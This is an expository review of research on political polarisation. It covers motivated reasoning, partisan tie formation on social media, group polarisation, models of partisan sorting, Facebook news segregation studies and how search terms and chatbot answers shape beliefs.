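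In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this on 1,111 American adults using a deliberately misleading table of results. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* explains the problem with the invented figures below, for cities with and without gun control. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share of cities where crime rose |
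|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Many people notice that 223 is bigger than 75, or bigger than 107, and conclude that gun control raises crime. The right comparison is between the percentages, which participants did not see. Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control than of those without it, so the figures suggest that gun control lowers crime. If the researchers swap the headings "rose" and "fell", the tempting answer is that gun control lowers crime, and the right answer is that it raises crime.

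In the version of the problem about a cream for skin rashes, participants who scored better on a test of numeracy (skill with numbers) did better, and politics made no difference. In the version about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it favoured their side than when it hurt their side. Among less numerate partisans, the gap was 25 points.

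Kahan and colleagues attribute the difference to when people stop thinking. If the tempting answer suits their side, numerate people accept it like everybody else. If it goes against their side, they keep going until they find the mistake, which less numerate people cannot do. The explanation is ingenious, but the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points either way. Only about a tenth of the sample counted as "highly numerate", which meant getting seven of nine questions right.

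Other researchers have mostly failed to find the pattern. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent success, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. The failures differ in their findings. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019), which gave 746 Western Europeans a problem about immigration, reports a motivated numeracy effect but no greater polarisation among the numerate. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans on any of its pandemic problems, so there was no partisan bias for numeracy to magnify.

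Kahan and Ellen Peters, a co-author of the original study, replied that the failed replications relied on small or unrepresentative samples. A 2017 guest post on the website of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project criticised one of them, which Ballarini and Sloman had reported as part of a study testing a way to reduce bias.

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their own study to meet these objections. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population, after one of the original authors had agreed that the panel was good enough. Each participant got a problem about one of five issues. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped them just as much when the answer was unwelcome as when it was welcome. On gun control, Kahan's own topic, the partisan gap was 19 points in the less numerate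 half and 2 points in the more numerate half, which is the opposite direction from Kahan's result. However, the difference between those two gaps was not statistically significant, and only about 470 people got the gun control problem.

The claim that clever people are the most partisan reasoners therefore looks doubtful. The evidence has held up better for the simpler claim that people interpret the same figures differently when politics is involved.

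### Disagreement without bias

People can judge evidence differently without being biased. The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised this objection to research on climate opinion in 2019. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand extend it to the field's standard experimental designs in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. A person with good grounds for a belief should be suspicious of a source that contradicts it. When physicists seemed to have measured particles travelling faster than light in 2011, their colleagues correctly suspected faulty equipment.

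Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about H, the claim that the death penalty deters murder. Ann puts its probability at 0.8 and Ben puts it at 0.2. Both give a probability of 0.5 that a source new to them always tells the truth, and 0.5 that it says "not H" whatever the facts are. The source then says that H is false.

To apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, people who are told that a hypothesis H is false should list the ways they could have heard this and compare how likely each was.

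| How they could have heard "not H" | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| H is true, and the source always says "not H" | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| H is false, and the source is truthful | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| H is false, and the source always says "not H" | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Ann's belief in H falls to 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67, and Ben's falls to 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.11. Ann's trust in the source falls from 0.5 to about 0.17, while Ben's falls only to about 0.44.

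Ann and Ben followed the same rule and gave the message the same weight. Each thought it twice as likely if H was false as if H was true, so each halved the odds on H. Ann's odds went from 4:1 to 2:1, and Ben's from 1:4 to 1:8. Ann would still look biased to an observer, because she heard something she disagreed with, thought less of the source and went on believing H. Ann and Ben's different ratings of the source resemble those of the students in 1979, though neither of them wanted a particular conclusion to be true.

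Ann and Ben have not polarised, since the gap between them has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.56. They can polarise if they start with different opinions of the source. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it always states the opposite of the truth and a 30 per cent chance that it is honest, while Ben gives the opposite odds. On hearing "not H", Ann's belief rises to 0.90 and Ben's falls to 0.10. Both have still reasoned correctly. Partisans who distrust each other's media are in a similar position.

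Taber and Lodge grant that somebody who has thought hard about an issue may reasonably trust those thoughts over the claims of political opponents, and that one could replace "bias" with "skepticism" throughout their article. They answer that evidence has to be able to count against a belief. A person who distorts all new information to fit what they already think can no longer learn from the world. That is true, but we can't tell from ratings of argument strength who is doing this, because Ann's ratings would look much the same.

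The objection matters less to the wider question about feeds than it might seem. Ann would distrust the same source in a chronological feed, so her disagreement with Ben still comes from the users and not the software. The objection does change the remedy, though. If Ann is already reasoning well, telling her to be more open-minded is useless, and it would make more sense to find a source she has grounds to trust.

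### Looking for the motive

Kahan, in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, accepts that experiments must distinguish motivated reasoning from honest Bayesian updating. He proposes holding the evidence fixed, varying whether it favours a person's group, and testing whether the person gives it a different weight. The gun ban experiment does roughly this by keeping the numbers the same and swapping the headings. But swapping the headings also changes whether the result fits what the person already believed about guns. Most Democrats have both a group loyalty and a prior belief that favour gun control, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

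Researchers can try to separate political motive from prior belief statistically. When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for what participants already believed about the issue, the advantage for politically welcome answers fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, and prior belief made a separate difference of about 6 points. This favours some kind of motive or loyalty over belief alone, but not conclusively, because a survey measures beliefs imperfectly and the influence of any beliefs it misses will look like an effect of politics.

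A better approach is to compare people who share a belief but have different things at stake. Kunda describes an experiment in which people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, though they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described the risk as mild.

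An even better test is to assign the motive at random. *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024) did this with 4,000 American adults. Some could choose only which climate charity would receive a donation, while others could keep the money for themselves, which gave them a reason to convince themselves that climate change was not a serious problem. Stoetzer and Zimmermann expected this to increase denial but found no evidence that it did. Kahan's theory about group loyalty survives this result, since a few dollars may be a weaker motive than the good opinion of one's friends, but the theory is hard to test if it needs a stronger motive than experimenters can supply.

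### Biased or just not thinking

The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue instead that people accept dubious political claims because they don't think much about them. In 2019 they compared people's judgements of true and false news headlines with their scores on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. Reflective people were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the headlines favoured their own side. If people mainly used their reasoning to defend their politics, the reflective ones should have been more likely to believe false headlines that favoured their side.

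The numeracy result of Stagnaro, Rand, Ben Tappin and colleagues fits this account well. So does *Motivated Numeracy* (Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson, 2023), a conference study in which people received a politically charged numerical problem and then a clearer version of it. Their first conclusions leaned towards their ideology, and the lean dropped significantly with the clearer version. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025), by the same three researchers and two others, examines whether making such problems easier helps people overcome the bias.

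A defender of motivated reasoning can explain the simpler-problem result too. Kunda always held that people need a respectable case for what they want to believe, and a clearer problem leaves them less room to build one. The two explanations differ more sharply over effort. Taber and Lodge's committed students spent longer reading the arguments they disliked and wrote down more objections to them, which is hard to explain as laziness.

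Inattention is also an incomplete explanation, because carelessness alone would produce mistakes in every direction, and the mistakes in these experiments tend to favour the person's own side. Careless people must be relying on something else, most likely what they already believe or what their side usually says. Inattention and prior belief therefore work better as a single explanation, in which people trust whatever sounds right and check only when something sounds wrong.

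How these results apply to a feed depends partly on speed. Taber and Lodge's students could spend as long as they liked on each argument. A person scrolling through dozens of posts has seconds for each, which is enough to like or dismiss it but hardly enough to construct a rebuttal. Quick reactions based on existing beliefs probably explain more of people's behaviour on a feed, and elaborate self-deception less, except among the minority who stay to argue.

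People rated the two death penalty studies about as unevenly in 2014 as Stanford students had in 1979. The samples are too different for a close comparison, but nothing suggests that the bias has grown sharply. American thermometer ratings show that affective polarisation, which none of the founding experiments measured, did grow between 2000 and 2016. A stable bias cannot explain that increase by itself, but it could contribute if people now have more partisan material to react to. *Diving into the divide* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a review of about 400 articles on cognitive bias and online polarisation, concluded that the effect of bias depends on the setting. If so, polarisation rose because of changes around users, such as in their media, their parties or the people they spend time with.

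## The case that social networks and group identity drive polarisation

Americans have come to dislike the other party more, while their cognitive biases seem to have changed little. Researchers who blame social networks think that Americans' social circles changed instead, and that people take their politics from those they know and the groups they feel they belong to. If so, neither a chronological feed nor better reasoning would help much. The feed would still show posts from accounts that people chose to follow, most of which may be on their own side, and someone can weigh every argument fairly and still despise the people making it. *Becoming an Ideologue* (Rawlings, 2022) tests a strong version of this view, that the political segregation of personal networks is at the root of recent polarisation in the United States.

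### Choosing company by party

Homophily is the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves. Americans are more likely to be connected online to people who share their party, but this does not show that they choose whom to follow based on party. Two Democrats may follow each other because they live in the same city or like the same music, or because the platform suggested it.

Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, ruled out other reasons for same-party ties by having accounts follow users at random. They created eight Twitter accounts that looked like ordinary people and differed only in which party they supported and how strongly. One randomly chosen account followed each of 842 users, and the researchers recorded who followed back. Users were nearly three times as likely to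 follow back an account from their own party as one from the other party, a difference of 9.3 percentage points. Democrats and Republicans showed this preference about equally.

The accounts were strangers to the users and were assigned at random, so neither mutual friends nor a recommendation algorithm can explain the gap. However, the accounts also retweeted political posts from their own side, so users may have followed them back just to see more posts they agreed with. That would be selective exposure, which would support the case for cognitive bias instead.

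Mosleh, Martel and Rand (2024), in *Psychological Underpinnings of Partisan Bias in Tie Formation on Social Media*, separated the two motives by making half of their accounts look like obvious bots. In a pretest, people expected the bots' posts to be about as useful as those of the human-looking accounts. If users only wanted the posts, they should have favoured their own party's bots as strongly as their own party's humans. The 3,013 users in the experiment were more likely to follow back a fellow partisan than an opponent, by 17.9 percentage points for human-looking accounts and 4.7 points for bots. Users followed bots back less often overall, which would by itself shrink the gap for bots. The partisan preference was still weaker for bots in relative terms, but this difference was only just statistically significant.

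The field experiment also included human-looking accounts with no party. Users followed these back 8.1 percentage points less often than accounts from their own party and 9.9 points more often than accounts from the other party, so attraction to their own party and aversion to the other mattered about equally. In a follow-up survey of 990 people with Twitter accounts, aversion was clearly stronger than attraction. The survey included people who were less political, whereas everyone in the field experiment had retweeted Fox News or MSNBC.

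Content still mattered to the survey's participants. Among those who said they would follow back an account from their own party and gave a usable explanation, 76 per cent mentioned wanting to see what it posted and 54 per cent mentioned making friends. Following an account takes only a click, so it may be weak evidence of how people choose their real friends. Neither experiment measured whether gaining like-minded contacts changed anyone's opinions or feelings.

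### Clusters without proof of influence

If people prefer their own side, platforms should divide into like-minded clusters. Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2021), in *The echo chamber effect on social media*, looked for such clusters in data from more than a million active users of four platforms. They estimated each user's leaning from the news sites they linked to or the pages they liked, then compared it with the average leaning of that user's contacts. On Twitter and Facebook, the two matched closely. Reddit users formed a single left-leaning community, and users of Gab, a lightly moderated platform, formed a single right-leaning one.

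Cinelli and colleagues point out that the single community they found on Reddit may itself be an echo chamber. The data came from individual discussion boards, so users may have already sorted themselves by choosing a board. The researchers could also estimate a leaning for only 15 per cent of users in the Reddit politics data, compared with 95 per cent in the Twitter data on abortion.

Users on Twitter and Facebook form clear like-minded clusters, but this does not show that contact changed anyone's opinion, because people who already agreed may have found each other. Cinelli and colleagues simulated how a message would spread on these two platforms and found that it would mostly reach people who shared the sender's leaning. The simulation passes messages along existing ties, so this result follows from the clustering already present in the network. It also does not model whether anyone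 believes the message.

Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, found that users' opinions were closer to those of their contacts than they would be in a randomly rewired network. The effect was stronger for accounts people followed than for accounts they replied to. However, the data on follows covered abortion, gun control and similar disputes, while the data on replies covered American politics and Covid-19, so some of the difference may come from the topics.

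Clusters may also look tighter than they would if they were based on what people read, because researchers usually reconstruct them from public actions. Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026), in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, built a copy of a social media platform that recorded people's attention and engagement separately. In Britain and the United States, ideology was more strongly associated with engagement than with attention.

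### What discussion does to a like-minded group

Social psychologists have better evidence of influence from face-to-face groups. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni asked French students to discuss President de Gaulle, whom they liked, and Americans, whom they did not. After the discussion, the students were more favourable to de Gaulle and more critical of Americans. Discussion among people who lean the same way moves the group further in that direction, an effect called group polarisation. If opposing groups each hold such discussions separately, issue polarisation between them grows.

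Cass Sunstein based much of his argument in *Republic.com* on this effect, and in 2005 he tested it with David Schkade and Reid Hastie. They had about sixty people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups with others from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, and members of each group came to agree more with each other. All the groups were like-minded, so the experiment does not show how much less the same people would have moved in politically mixed groups.

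Psychologists have proposed two explanations. One is that group members hear new arguments, most of which favour the side the group already prefers. Suppose the members collectively know six arguments for gun control and two against, but each person starts with only two for and one against. Once they have shared all their arguments, the balance each person knows has gone from 2:1 to 3:1, and a reasonable person would become more convinced.

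The other explanation is social comparison. Someone who rates their support for gun control at 6 out of 10 may feel like a firm supporter until they learn that the group's average is 7. To remain a firm supporter in the group's eyes, they move to 7 or higher, without having heard any arguments. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments found evidence for both processes, but arguments had the larger effects.

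Social comparison may matter more on a feed than it did in the laboratory, because even a post with no argument usually shows how many people liked it, and readers can use that count to judge where their group stands. However, the laboratory groups were closed, while social media users can usually see and answer the other side. Group polarisation therefore explains what happens in closed forums better than what happens on open platforms.

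### Strangers who share a party

The sociologist Petter Törnberg argues in *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022) that social media polarise people by connecting them to others outside their local circle.

In a town where left-wing and right-wing voters live side by side, many people who vote differently may still support the same football team or agree about a new road, so nobody is an opponent on everything. The sociologist Lewis Coser argued in the 1950s that such cross-cutting conflicts help hold a society together. Other towns have their own mixtures of opinion, so knowing how someone votes reveals little about their other views.

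Social media then put people from different towns in touch. These people have no neighbours or local quarrels in common, but they may share a party, and they begin to influence one another along party lines. Local differences fade, and separate disagreements line up into one national divide, a process called partisan sorting. In a 2022 interview with Justin Hendrix, published as *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division*, Törnberg gave the example of face masks, which became the subject of intense conflict only once they were drawn into politics.

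Törnberg tested the idea with a computer model. Komuro (2025), in *The impact of digital media-driven affective polarisation on epidemic dynamics*, adapts it and sets out the formulas. Each simulated person has a permanent party and a set of opinions that can change. At each step, the program picks one person and gathers some possible contacts, partly from that person's neighbours and partly from the whole population. The share from the whole population represents the influence of digital media. The program then scores each possible contact:

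Similarity = (2 if they share a party + number of shared opinions) ÷ (2 + total number of opinions)

The chance that a person chooses a contact is proportional to this score raised to the power h, which represents homophily. The person then copies one of the contact's opinions that differs from their own. In the invented example below, there are five opinions, and Maria, who votes for the left, has two possible contacts.

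| | Party | Opinions shared with Maria | Similarity | Chance of contact if h = 1 | Chance of contact if h = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, a neighbour | Right | 4 of 5 | 4/7 | 44% | Under 0.1% |
| Priya, a stranger | Left | 3 of 5 | 5/7 | 56% | Over 99.9% |

Without digital media, Maria would meet Tom and they would grow more alike. When she can meet strangers online and strongly prefers people like herself (homophily), she almost always picks Priya, who shares her party but fewer of her opinions than Tom does. If Maria then copies Priya's opinion on an issue where she and Tom had agreed, she and Tom drop from four shared opinions to three without ever arguing.

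The model measures polarisation as the average share of opinions that members of the same party have in common, minus the average share that members of different parties have in common. The result is about 0 if party is unrelated to opinion, and 1 if each party is unanimous and the two agree on nothing. Törnberg found that once homophily passes a critical level, more contact with strangers means more polarisation. Komuro ran an adapted version with 1,000 simulated people 100 times at each of 51 levels of digital media influence. Past a threshold, polarisation again rose with contact beyond the neighbourhood.

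In Törnberg's account, local bubbles limit polarisation, and people become more polarised when they leave them. This is the opposite of the usual echo chamber explanation, in which people become polarised because they are cut off from those who disagree. The University of Amsterdam's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022) quotes Törnberg's comparison of the internet to the island in *Lord of the Flies*, where stranded boys split into warring tribes.

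However, the model does not include conflict between opponents. Its people only ever become more like those they meet, and under strong homophily they mostly meet people who resemble them. Maria leaves one bubble for a larger one made up of people from her own party. So the model shows that wider contact can sort people by party, but not that clashes with opponents do so.

Some of the model's assumptions also favour its conclusion. Nobody in the model can change party, although a real voter who disagreed with a party on everything might leave it. Komuro places party members at random across the network and acknowledges that real neighbours may be more likely to share a party. If they are, neighbourhoods are less politically mixed than the model assumes, and contact with strangers would probably have less effect. *What Contributes to Affective Polarization in Networked Online Environments*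 (2025) adds that Törnberg's models leave out many other influences that operate at the same time.

### From sorting to dislike

Törnberg's title refers to affective polarisation, but the model measures agreement. To connect the two, Törnberg relies on research suggesting that people dislike opponents more when many of their differences coincide. Mason (2015) argues that as Americans' ideologies lined up with their parties, social hostility grew more than the extremity of their positions did, so voters may agree on many things and still be hostile to each other.

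Researchers disagree about how much polarisation depends on group identity. *The Rise of Affective Polarization* compares two kinds of sorting in American data from 1952 to 2020. Demographic sorting, the alignment of party with social background, can explain at most 2.5 per cent of the rise in affective polarisation since 1980, while sorting by attitudes can explain 53 to 63 per cent. These estimates seriously challenge the view that the parties dislike each other mainly because their supporters now come from different social backgrounds.

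This is less of a problem for Törnberg, because it is opinions that line up in the model. The attitudes in the study include feelings about social groups as well as views on policy, so group loyalty may account for part of the larger figure. But the same data show that attitudes have sorted substantially since 1972, so social media cannot have started the process, though they may have sped it up.

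Evidence of actual conflict comes from a Dutch argument over Zwarte Piet, a traditional holiday character whom white people play in blackface. In *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) studied about 430,000 tweets on the subject from December 2017 to May 2019. They labelled a sample by hand according to whether the writer agreed or disagreed with the user mentioned, then trained software to label the rest.

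The share of ties connecting the two camps depended on the type of tie. It was only 3.5 per cent for retweets, which suggests isolation, but 64.5 per cent for mentions, which suggests open debate. Earlier researchers had reached opposite conclusions about echo chambers partly because some counted retweets and others counted mentions. The software classified 81.6 per cent of the ties between camps as hostile and 96.6 per cent of those within a camp as friendly. In *Hyperconnectivity, Not Isolation* (2026), Axel Bruns likewise argues that people who worry about echo chambers are focusing on the wrong problem.

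Keuchenius and colleagues suggest that conflict with outsiders strengthens solidarity within the group, which then leads to more conflict. Their data fit this explanation but cannot establish it, because people who already despised each other would have written the same tweets. The dispute they studied was about racism and national tradition, and less contentious subjects might produce friendlier exchanges.

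### The loudest members

People encounter an unrepresentative sample of their political opponents online. The Pew Research Center found in 2019 that 10 per cent of American adults on Twitter wrote 97 per cent of the tweets mentioning national politics. If these users are angrier or more extreme than the rest of their party, readers will misjudge its other members.

People overestimate how common extreme views and toxic behaviour are. *The Perception Gap* (2019), by the research group More in Common, reported that Democrats and Republicans believed about 55 per cent of their opponents held extreme views, when the real figure was about 30 per cent. Angela Lee and colleagues found a larger error in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (2025). On average, participants thought that 43 per cent of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments, when the true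 figure was about 3 per cent. Neither comparison proves that social media caused the error, since television and politicians also give prominence to extreme opponents.

Approval from other users encourages people to express more outrage. William Brady and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Users who got more likes and shares for expressing outrage expressed more of it later. Some news events could have caused this pattern by making people both angrier and more likely to like posts, so the researchers also ran experiments on a simulated platform. Participants who received more approval for outraged posts learned to choose them more often.

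In a 2023 study, Brady and colleagues asked Twitter users how angry they had felt when they wrote particular political tweets, and showed the tweets to other people. The readers tended to see more outrage than the writers reported. Someone who writes an angry post to get likes may therefore make opponents think the other side hates them more than it does.

Personal acquaintances may correct people's impressions of the other party. In *Partisanship Meets Social Networks*, Baldassarri and de Jong (2025) found that Americans with a more politically mixed circle of friends and acquaintances felt less animosity towards the other party. Less hostile people may keep more mixed company, but in an experiment, drawing participants' attention to similarities between their acquaintances in the two parties also reduced hostility.

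### Who builds the network?

One objection is that platforms recommend whom to follow, so their algorithms partly shape the network. The follow-back experiments show that people prefer their own side when no algorithm has introduced them, but not how much of an actual network comes from that preference.

Suppose users accept 15 per cent of suggested accounts from their own party and 5 per cent from the other, roughly the preference that Mosleh and colleagues found. If a platform suggests equal numbers from each party, 75 per cent of the resulting ties will be within a party. If nine in ten suggestions are from the user's own party, that share rises to 96 per cent. The same suggestions would produce 90 per cent if users had no preference. Users' preferences and the platform's suggestions multiply each other's effect, so we cannot tell from a segregated network which mattered more.

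Feeds can also change whom people follow, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X. But segregation does not require algorithms. In Törnberg's simulations, echo chambers form when people leave communities where they no longer fit (*Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity*, 2026).

In Technology Networks' *How partisan politics leads to echo chambers on social media*, David Rand, one of the researchers behind the follow-back experiments, says that friend suggestions would have to work actively against people's preferences to produce more mixed networks. He adds that it is unclear whether ties across party lines would reduce polarisation. Platforms also have no control over where people live, and *Physical partisan proximity outweighs online ties in predicting US voting outcomes* found that physical surroundings predicted votes better than online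 connections did. However, a good predictor of how people vote may not be what makes them dislike the other side.

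## Whether the algorithm or the user narrows what people see

A news story has to pass three filters before a social media user reads it. A friend or followed page has to post it, the ranking software has to place it high enough to reach the screen, and the user has to click. Opposing views can drop out at each step, so researchers compare the share of opposing stories before and after each one. The software controls the ranking and the user controls the click, but the first step is harder to attribute because users choose their friends and pages, sometimes from the platform's suggestions.

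### Three filters on Facebook

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) made this comparison for 10.1 million American users who stated their ideology on their profiles. The researchers studied links to "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, shared between July 2014 and January 2015. They scored each story by the average ideology of the users who shared it, and called it cross-cutting if it came from the side opposed to the reader's.

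Ranking made a cross-cutting story 8 per cent less likely to appear than a like-minded one for liberals, and 5 per cent less likely for conservatives. Among the stories that appeared, liberals were 6 per cent less likely to click on a cross-cutting one, and conservatives 17 per cent less likely. The figures in the last two rows of the table are approximate because they apply these reductions to the share that friends posted.

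| Share of hard news that was cross-cutting | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If it came from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Posted by friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the feed | about 23% | about 34% |
| Clicked | about 21% | about 30% |

Liberals' friend networks filtered out far more opposing news than ranking and clicking combined, while conservatives' friend networks and clicks filtered out similar amounts. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choice limited exposure more than the algorithm did. If choice means clicking, this is true of the conservatives in their sample but not the liberals, for whom ranking removed slightly more than clicking did.

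The researchers worked for Facebook, which also funded the study. They report that the company placed no restrictions on their work beyond its data policy and ethics review. The sample is a bigger problem, because people who state their ideology on their profile may have more partisan friends and habits than people who don't.

The steps are also less distinct than they appear in the table. Friends' posts offered about 3.8 billion chances to see a hard news story, and users saw one on screen 903 million times. Ranking and how far people scrolled both explain part of that drop. The researchers also adjusted the click rates for a story's position in the feed. If the software placed opposing stories lower down, the resulting loss of clicks would not be attributed to either the software or the user.

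Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the study, later acknowledged in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that the emphasis on individual choice had ignored the possible influence of Facebook's friend recommendations. If those recommendations favoured like-minded people, the platform caused some of the narrowing that the table attributes to friends.

### More segregation in 2020

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, repeated the exercise for the 2020 election, using aggregated data on 208 million American users. They measured segregation on a scale from 0, where liberals and conservatives have exactly the same sources, to 1, where they have none in common. Segregation was high among the stories people could have seen, higher among those they saw, and highest among those they engaged with. A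 substantial part of the news on Facebook had an exclusively conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent, and that part contained most of the stories that Meta's fact-checkers had identified as misinformation.

The results differ from 2015 partly because the earlier study covered only what friends posted. Green, McCabe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Curation Bubbles* that the later study also covered Facebook's Pages and Groups. People often follow a political page because of its politics, whereas they may stay friends with a relative they disagree with.

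Researchers disagree about the role of ranking, and the answer depends on whether they count outlets or individual stories. Suppose a newspaper publishes one column attacking the president and another defending the president. A hundred liberals read the first and a hundred conservatives read the second. Segregation is 0 when measured by outlet, because both groups read the same newspaper, and 1 when measured by story, because they read different columns.

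In a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, Messing (2023) pointed out that ranking increased segregation only in the figures for outlets; in the figures for stories, it was about the same before and after ranking. The story figures are the better guide, since González-Bailón and colleagues had themselves warned that counting by outlet understates segregation.

González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the overall average masked opposing effects. Ranking increased segregation in what people saw from friends and pages, and among the users most interested in politics, but substantially reduced it in what people saw from groups. Messing accepts that there are small increases of this kind. So the data do not show that ranking made the average American's political news on Facebook more segregated in 2020, but it probably did for some kinds of post and for the users most interested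 in politics.

The platform changed between the two studies and has changed again since. According to Messing's longer account, liberals seem to have seen far more cross-cutting news in 2020 than in 2014, and conservatives less. *Engagement, Content Quality and Ideology over Time on the Facebook URL Dataset* (2024) identifies two moments when the ideological gap in news on Facebook widened and the quality of that news fell, and discusses a possible link to two major updates of the feed's algorithm. Engagement rose after the first and fell after the second. The timing suggests a connection, but other events could have caused the same changes.

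### How much clicking adds

Segregation measures whether two groups read different things, which need not mean that they read differently slanted things. If Democrats and Republicans lived in different towns and read only neutral local news, segregation would be complete. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, therefore measured slant from the text. They trained a language model on expert ratings and used it to score about a million hard news articles that the 100 most visited American outlets published in 2019. The scores run from −2.5 (very left-wing) to 2.5 (very right-wing), and the measure of polarisation in news reading is:

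(average slant of Republicans' articles − average slant of Democrats' articles) ÷ 5

A value of 0 means that both groups read equally slanted news, and 1 means that each reads only the most extreme articles on its own side. For articles that people clicked on through Facebook, the value was 0.17, about the gap between an average article in the *Washington Post* and one in the conservative *Washington Times*.

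For articles that merely appeared in people's feeds, the result was 0.14, so 82 per cent of the gap would have remained if everybody had clicked at random. This agrees with the 2015 study's finding that most of the narrowing happens before the click. The algorithm did not necessarily cause all of that 82 per cent, because a feed also reflects the user's friends, the pages they follow and their earlier clicks.

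Braghieri and colleagues roughly estimated that if feeds had contained only what friends shared, the partisan gap in what people saw would still have been at least 59 per cent of its actual size. The rest of the gap could come from ranking, from followed pages and groups, or from both. The estimate relies on the 2015 study's figures for who is friends with whom, which were several years old by then.

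A comparison within individuals gives better evidence that Facebook has an effect beyond people's own tastes. One study used browsing records from 1,637 registered Democrats and Republicans to compare the articles each person reached through Facebook with those they reached in other ways. The gap between the parties was larger for articles reached through Facebook, by about 16 per cent of the average gap. A person's general preference for partisan news cannot explain this, because the study compares each person with themselves. But people may use Facebook in a different mood or for different topics, and the comparison does not separate the effect of Facebook's ranking from the effect of what friends share.

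### What people type into a search box

Ronald Robertson and colleagues (*Nature*, 2023) recorded the results Google Search showed volunteers and the links they followed during the American elections of 2018 and 2020. In both years, the news sources people chose matched their party more closely, and were less reliable, than the sources Google had shown them. Clicking therefore narrowed people's news further than the results page had. But the results already depended on what people had typed, so the comparison misses any narrowing caused by their choice of search terms.

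Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, examined that earlier step in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, nuclear energy and crime rates, and wrote a search term they would use to learn more. Someone who thinks caffeine is harmful might type "caffeine health risks". An assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. The correlation between belief and search term ranged from 0.13 to 0.24 across the topics. When another group picked a food or drink they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34, yet only 8 per cent said they had been looking for confirmation.

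Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to google one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed on all six topics, by between 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates and 1.39 for nuclear energy. The wording of the search terms probably did not cause these differences, because beliefs did not differ when the researchers assigned different search terms about caffeine but secretly showed everyone the same balanced results.

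These large effects overstate what happens in ordinary searches, because everyone in the experiment used a slanted phrase. When people wrote their own search terms, only 9 to 34 per cent leaned either way, depending on the topic. A further study of 751 people gives a better idea of the everyday effect. Some used their own search terms and others had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks". People who started one point apart on the belief scale were expected to finish 0.64 points apart with their own terms and 0.55 points apart with the balanced term. Balanced searching brought people closer together, but most of the original difference remained.

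The same pattern appeared with a chatbot. The researchers showed 774 people an answer from ChatGPT 3.5 to one of two opposite queries on four topics. The answers mentioned the other side, but beliefs still moved in the direction of the query, by about half a standard deviation for gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy. That model is several generations old, and chatbots don't have to take a query literally. Microsoft's Bing, which used a newer model, turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for "nuclear energy pros and cons", though not consistently.

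Leung and Urminsky conclude that changing the algorithm works better than changing the user. Doing a second search did not weaken the link between people's first and final beliefs, although that study had only 130 participants. Asking people beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search roughly halved the gap between the two assigned groups, from 1.67 points to 0.87. In separate studies, the researchers gave people broader results whatever they had typed. In one, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental ability. Those who got a deliberately balanced answer finished with a more favourable view of ageing than those who got the most relevant answer (3.98 against 3.40), and found it just as useful.

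This evidence supports changing the algorithm less strongly than it seems to, because no study directly compared the two remedies. The chatbot result also shows only that the average belief rose, not that optimists and pessimists about ageing moved closer together.

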